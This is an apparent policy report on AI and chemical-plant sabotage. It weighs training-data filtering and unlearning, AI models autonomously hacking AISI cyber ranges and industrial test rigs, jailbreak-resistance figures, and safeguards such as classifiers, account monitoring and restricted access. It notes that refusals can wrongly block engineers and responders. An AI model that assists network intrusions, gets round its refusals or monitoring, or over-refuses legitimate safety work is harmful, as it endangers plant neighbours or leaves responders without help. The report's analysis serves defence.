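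Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge with only slight harm to its knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. This gives some reason to hope that a developer could remove knowledge of sabotage and keep process safety, but that separation would probably be harder. Medicine and biology have separate literatures, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart. There is hardly any separate literature on sabotaging chemical plants, and most of what a saboteur might read is the safety literature.

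A broader filter makes the problem worse. Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only Wikipedia's biology articles with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The broader filter removed more biology knowledge but disproportionately damaged knowledge of the related subjects. Filtering out everything about hazardous chemicals would probably have the same effect.

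*ConceptGuard* (2026) proposes a different goal for unlearning, which is to prevent harmful uses of a concept while preserving harmless ones. Its benchmark pairs examples of both. This approach would suit process engineering well if it worked, but the model would have to keep the underlying knowledge to support the harmless uses. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model keeps dangerous knowledge by design and refuses to share it unless the company running the model inserts a special marker. This safeguard operates when the model is used, and it depends on the company keeping control of the model.

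Filtering can also make it harder to control how a model responds. Rathi and Radford trained their token-filtered models to refuse health questions in general. But the models' internal activity didn't reliably show whether a passage was about neurology or infectious disease, so a developer would have little control over how a filtered model treats separate parts of the removed subject. If the same held for chemical plants, a developer could probably train a filtered model to refuse the whole subject, but would struggle to make it distinguish a question about planning an attack from one about planning an evacuation.

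Losing safety knowledge could easily do more harm than the removal prevents. If engineers and emergency services rely on AI models to prevent and handle accidents, slightly worse advice might kill more people than the removal saves. The size of both effects is unknown. Engineers also have textbooks, colleagues and their own plant's manuals, and a sensible company wouldn't rely on a chatbot's memory to run a chemical plant. The people most affected might be those with the least other help, such as small firms, volunteer fire brigades or residents who want to know what chemicals a nearby factory stores.

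Filtering also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment research is producing tools for censors, notes that keyword filters can remove specific facts and historical events fairly easily, while abstract ideas require more sophisticated methods. A keyword filter aimed at dangerous facilities might leave a model unable to discuss the Bhopal disaster, which would benefit a company with a poor safety record and do little to stop a saboteur.

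### What a model can look up or work out

Even perfect filtering affects only the knowledge stored in a model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. When they supplied the summary with the question, both filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Additional training after pretraining made the filtered models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied documents and an attempt to restore the knowledge.

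Many facts about sites are public, and a search tool could supply them. The facts stored in a model's parameters date from its training, so someone who wanted current information would have to search for it anyway. Removing an old address or tank inventory from the parameters would make little difference to that person.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little danger in such cases, because anyone who can give it a search tool can also use the tool directly. This is a good argument about single facts, but it is weaker when the danger lies in combining many of them, which is slow for a person and quick for an AI agent. The 1999 compromise over American worst-case scenarios relied on keeping that work slow. A model with search can remove some of the delay wherever the separate facts are online, even if its developer filtered its training text.

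A filtered model can still use documents it is given, so a plant operator could supply the plant's own manual and recover some of the lost safety knowledge. Filtering protects against attackers only if they can't get the same documents, so it works when the information is in a confidential manual but not when it is in a public textbook.

Another obstacle is that a model could infer knowledge that was removed from its training data, especially in general engineering. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained language models on scattered clues about a hidden concept. No single clue identified the concept, but the models could work it out and apply it to new tasks. A filter that judges documents one at a time can't detect a conclusion that a model reaches only by combining them.

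The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues suggest how much ability can survive when the relevant training data is removed. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out every viral protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, improving about 36% as much as models trained on unfiltered data (with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%). This is probably because viral proteins follow many of the same rules as other proteins, and the models learned those rules from the proteins that remained. Proteins are very different from chemical plants, though, so the result may not carry over.

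A capable model that understands pressure, corrosion and the behaviour of gases could similarly work out in general terms what might go wrong at a plant, as engineers do. This weakens the case for filtering general knowledge of plant hazards, because a developer would also have to remove the underlying engineering to prevent the inference. A model can't infer from engineering who works at a particular site or what the site is storing this month, but it could search for those facts, which weakens the case for filtering them too.

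It is unclear whether larger models will make these problems worse. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples it finds by searching. The leading models are far larger than any in these experiments and reason far better, so the published trends may not apply to them.

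### The case for removing some of it

The argument for removal is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor their questions, force them to keep a classifier running or recall the copies, and they can undo its training to refuse with little effort. Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining is one of the few safeguards that remain after download. People can reverse this too, but it stops those who don't try to restore the knowledge and makes it harder for those who do.

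A developer could get this benefit with little loss to honest users by removing only documents that gather assessments of security weaknesses at many sites, since few of those users need a public chatbot to recite them. The information in these documents is precise and rare, and O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to handle that kind of knowledge well. US law has already treated vulnerability assessments as too sensitive to publish, so the developer would be following an existing legal distinction rather than deciding for itself which parts of process engineering to remove.

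Such documents may also be easy to find, because American rules required holders to mark every page of a protected assessment. Suppose a simple search for these markings catches only 600 of the 1,000 targets in the earlier example, but wrongly flags just one harmless document in 100,000. It would remove about 1,000 harmless documents, a tenth as many as the two-stage filter, and few of them would be safety guides. Some would be regulations that explain the marking rules, and a person could check these and put them back. The search would miss 400 targets, but it could still be the better choice for a subject this entangled.

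Restoring removed knowledge is also less of a worry here than in biology. Someone who wanted to train the assessments back into a model would need copies of them, and could read those instead. The model might still help that person understand them, but filtering would not have prevented that anyway.

Filtering out confidential assessments would probably have little benefit. Most have never been on the public internet, so they are unlikely to be in the training text, and a search tool could find any that are still online. Filtering would matter most for documents that somebody published by mistake and later took down. A search engine may no longer find them, but a model trained on an old copy of the web might still reproduce their contents. Developers could check for such documents by running the same search over their own training text.

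## Which safeguards fit this risk, now that AI can hack?

Removing knowledge from a model helps least against digital sabotage, where someone breaks into a plant's computers to try to cause a chemical release. During 2026, AI models became able to break into well-protected company networks without human help, and filtering chemical texts out of their training data would not have prevented this. Other safeguards can work while someone is using a model or at the plant itself, but only those at the plant keep working once anyone can download a capable model.

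### The Zero Energy test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

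AISI deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges, but not into Zero Energy. It spent five months building and securing the network with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

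The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

That is correct, but the three conditions don't all weaken the result in the same way. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what an attacker could do with an equally capable model without them. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because alert staff might well notice an intruder who needs 15 hours, and the test can't show how often they would.

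### Simulated industrial sites

Zero Energy represents a company's ordinary computer network. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site, where computers monitor and operate physical equipment. Engineers call such systems operational technology.

Models went from barely starting Cooling Tower to completing it within a few months. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on models released up to February 2026, reports that the newest ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and never more than three. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an office network, so the result didn't show whether it could handle the industrial parts. By May a newer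 version had completed the whole range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Cooling Tower was an easier target than a real plant because the models began with access to the network and nobody was defending it. But the Zero Energy result is more relevant to industry than it first appears. Mythos Preview failed in April because it couldn't get past the office network, and models have since become much better at breaking into office networks.

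*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a trial that the American consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls.

The security company Frenos tested whether ten models could plan an attack on an industrial system, without carrying it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced did so in only 18% to 32%. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether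 the weaker ones were less skilled or more likely to refuse.

Booz Allen and Frenos both sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming results. A laboratory rig is also simpler than a working plant, and a plan that looks complete on paper may fail. These tests are fair evidence that AI can help an intruder reach and operate industrial equipment, but none tested whether an intruder could cause a large gas release.

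### The 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia

The closest precedent is an attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Hackers put malicious software into the plant's safety systems, which are meant to stop a process before it becomes dangerous. The plant shut down twice, and nobody was hurt.

In 2022 the US Justice Department charged a programmer at an institute linked to Russia's defence ministry over the attack, alleging that the software could have let the hackers damage the plant and injure people nearby. If so, they came closer to causing a serious industrial accident than almost any other hackers on record. But the attack only caused a loss of production, and the case doesn't show that the hackers could have caused a toxic release or wanted to.

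The earlier counts of attacks on chemical facilities ended too soon to include this case.

### From a network to a gas release

Someone who takes over an office network can steal files, read email or lock staff out of their computers. Office software is similar across companies, so a hacker's skills carry over easily from one to the next.

A digital saboteur who could send commands to a chemical plant's controls would still have to understand that plant's particular process, because plants differ in their equipment, materials and operation. To guard against faults, plants also have safety systems that are separate from the ordinary controls, protections that work without a computer, and staff who can step in. The usual response to a fault is to stop the process, so clumsy interference is more likely to cause a shutdown than a chemical release.

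If gas does escape, the harm still depends on how much there is, the wind and who is nearby. The chance that one digital attack causes mass casualties is therefore a product:

chance of mass casualties = chance of reaching the controls × chance that this leads to a large release × chance that the release harms more than 1,000 people

If these chances were 10%, 1% and 5% (invented numbers), one attack in 20,000 would cause mass casualties. If AI raised the first chance to 100%, the figure would be one in 2,000, and better hacking could not raise it further. If AI also raised the second chance to 10%, by helping the intruder understand the process, the figure would be one in 200.

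Nearly all the published tests concern the first of these chances. The second depends on process engineering and facts about the site, so a digital saboteur might need facility knowledge more than a physical one would. Removing that knowledge from a model has the limits described earlier, and an intruder might find the plant's own documents on its network anyway.

AI could also increase the number of attacks, because almost anyone can afford a run that costs $168. Most hackers want money or secrets and have no reason to poison anyone, but their intentions offer less protection in industry than elsewhere. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, as Sabin notes, so even a failed attack could disrupt essential operations. The most likely result is again a stoppage, but an accidental release is possible.

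In November 2026 the NCSC warned that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes organisations' exposure to years of "tech on the cheap". The warning covers all kinds of infrastructure and doesn't single out toxic gas.

### Why filtering can't remove hacking skill

A filter can remove a recipe for sarin because the recipe is in particular documents. Hacking is harder to remove because much of it is the ability to read code, notice a mistake and test an idea.

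*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working on its own. During the Zero Energy runs, OpenAI's models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had built the network privately and planted no vulnerabilities in it, so the models can't have memorised a solution from their training text.

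Developers can still leave out collections of malicious code, as Reflection says it did for its Beam model. This may make a model a little less useful to an unskilled hacker. But removing the underlying hacking ability would make the model worse at programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Security teams also use that ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

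### Safeguards and what they address

Every safeguard in this table addresses a different part of the risk.

| Safeguard | What it addresses | Cost to safety engineers and responders | After an equally capable model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Stated intent, and requests for help with hacking | Some honest questions go unanswered | Often easy to undo |
| Classifiers | Dangerous subjects in questions and answers | Some honest conversations stop, and the service costs more to run | No longer enforceable |
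| Account monitoring | Site facts and hacking skill combined over many conversations | Less privacy, and tighter limits for anyone wrongly flagged | No longer possible |
| Restricted access to models | Hacking skill | Small firms and fire services may not qualify | Little effect |
| Staff vetting | Physical access and trust | Personal data, delays and possible false matches | Unaffected |
| Plant security | Physical access, confidential site facts and digital break-ins | Money, and slower work on site | Unaffected |
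| Emergency planning | The harm after a release, whatever caused it | Staff time | Unaffected |

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals and classifiers work best when a user names a target or states a harmful aim, as in a request for help poisoning the neighbours of a named factory. Intent is much harder to judge when someone asks why a storage tank failed in a past accident, since nearly everyone who asks will be a student, an engineer or a journalist.

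Requests for hacking help are somewhat easier to recognise, and models have become better at refusing them. In an OpenAI test using requests designed to get round refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. These figures can't be used to estimate how many real attackers would succeed, because they depend on which requests OpenAI chose.

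In a similar test, Sharma and colleagues found that a model guarded by Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. They also asked 405 people to try to break an earlier version, offering rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that worked on nearly all the forbidden questions. But the example rules behind the classifiers mostly concern making a weapon, so these results are weak evidence of how well classifiers would stop someone planning to attack a plant.

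The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and users may end up paying for it. Wrong refusals are a more serious problem. An engineer who gets one while writing a safety assessment can rephrase the question or ask a colleague, but a fire officer dealing with a leaking tank may not have time. A developer could reduce this problem by letting emergency services use a less restrictive version, but it would have to verify who they are.

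Developers lose control of both safeguards once a model's weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards did little to hinder tests of two recent open-weight models.

### Monitoring accounts

Account monitoring seems a better fit for this risk than checking questions one at a time. Questions about a plant's layout, its suppliers and network security could each be innocent, but together they might be worrying. Automated systems or staff who can see several conversations together are more likely to notice that combination.

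OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to restrict a broader range of requests with both good and bad uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. It has also given its monitoring systems more context for these users. This has an advantage over a ban, because a wrongly flagged engineer loses some answers but keeps the rest of the service.

However, safety engineers are unusually likely to be flagged by mistake, because their job is to ask how things could go wrong at a particular plant. Security testers' questions look even more suspicious. Companies that hire them may also dislike having an AI developer examine their conversations, which could contain confidential facts about the site. Routinely storing these conversations would create another collection of sensitive information that somebody might steal.

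Monitoring also can't detect a plan that someone discusses with several companies' models, or one that never involves a chatbot, so it is mainly useful for catching people who reveal themselves on one service.

### Restricting access to the strongest models

A developer can also decide who gets a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a limited group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations. It gave them $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their own code before similar models became widely available.

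This is the only safeguard available to developers that directly addresses hacking skill without requiring a guess about what a user intends. It puts defenders who aren't on the list at a disadvantage. A small chemical distributor or a town's water department may store toxic gas, but neither is as obvious a candidate for early access as a large software company. Anthropic now has a programme for people who defend critical infrastructure, which the industrial security company Nozomi Networks has joined. Such programmes could reduce the disadvantage if they reach small sites as well as the firms that sell to large ones.

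Restricting access to a model mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model as capable at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, will appear between March and June 2027. It could take longer, because AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April on.

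A few months may be enough for a software company to fix a program and send out an update, but it is a short time for an industrial site. Sabin reports that many operators of critical services lack staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt services people depend on.

### Vetting and plant security

Staff vetting is aimed at insiders. They need an AI model's help least, so a chatbot's safeguards are least likely to stop them. The American vetting programme that lapsed in 2023 cost about a dollar a year for each person it covered. But vetting can't stop a hacker on another continent.

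Vetting places a modest burden on honest workers. GAO auditors note that a new programme would have to protect personal details such as birth dates and Social Security numbers. A worker mistaken for a suspect could lose their job. The old programme avoided some duplication by letting employers accept badges from other federal vetting schemes instead of sending workers' details to the government again.

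Plant security covers more of the risk than any other safeguard here. Fences and entry checks limit physical access, good record-keeping protects confidential facts about the site, and network security makes a digital break-in harder. Against hacking, AISI recommends regular software updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. These measures are worth having, but Zero Energy already followed many good practices and the models still got in. It is untested how much a team that watches the network and responds would help.

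Preventing every break-in may no longer be realistic, so industry groups increasingly emphasise resilience, the ability to keep operating or stop safely after an intruder gets in. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry, government and cybersecurity, argues that resilience should be a central aim of American AI security policy. The coalition has an interest in more spending on industrial security, but its argument suits chemical plants particularly well, because a plant that shuts down safely after a break-in loses money but does not poison anyone.

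American plants now have less outside help with this. CISA, the federal agency responsible for the chemical sector, still runs ChemLock, a free and voluntary programme of security assessments, training and exercises, but in reduced form. The agency told the GAO that it no longer has the means to work out which sites are high-risk, so it can't easily direct the remaining help to the sites where a release would do the most harm.

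Plant security slows down legitimate work. Engineers may have to wait for permission to enter a building or connect a laptop, and contractors can lose hours at the gate. If confidentiality rules are too strict, the fire service may not know what is in a tank until it arrives, so a sensible plan gives responders that information in advance.

### Planning for a release

Emergency planning helps with a release whatever the cause, including accidents, so planners don't have to guess who might attack or what an attacker knows. It mainly requires money and time for drills, and engineers and responders benefit from it directly.

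Gas can kill within minutes, as it did at Graniteville, so most protective measures have to be in place before a release. Residents need to recognise the alarm and have already practised the instructions, and planners need to limit the building of homes beside large stores of toxic gas.

Companies can also keep less of a dangerous chemical on site, or none, as the authorities planned for ammonia at Horlivka. Smaller stocks reduce the harm that an accident, an insider or a hacker can cause, however good AI models become. But a plant with smaller stocks may need more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the risk onto roads and railways.
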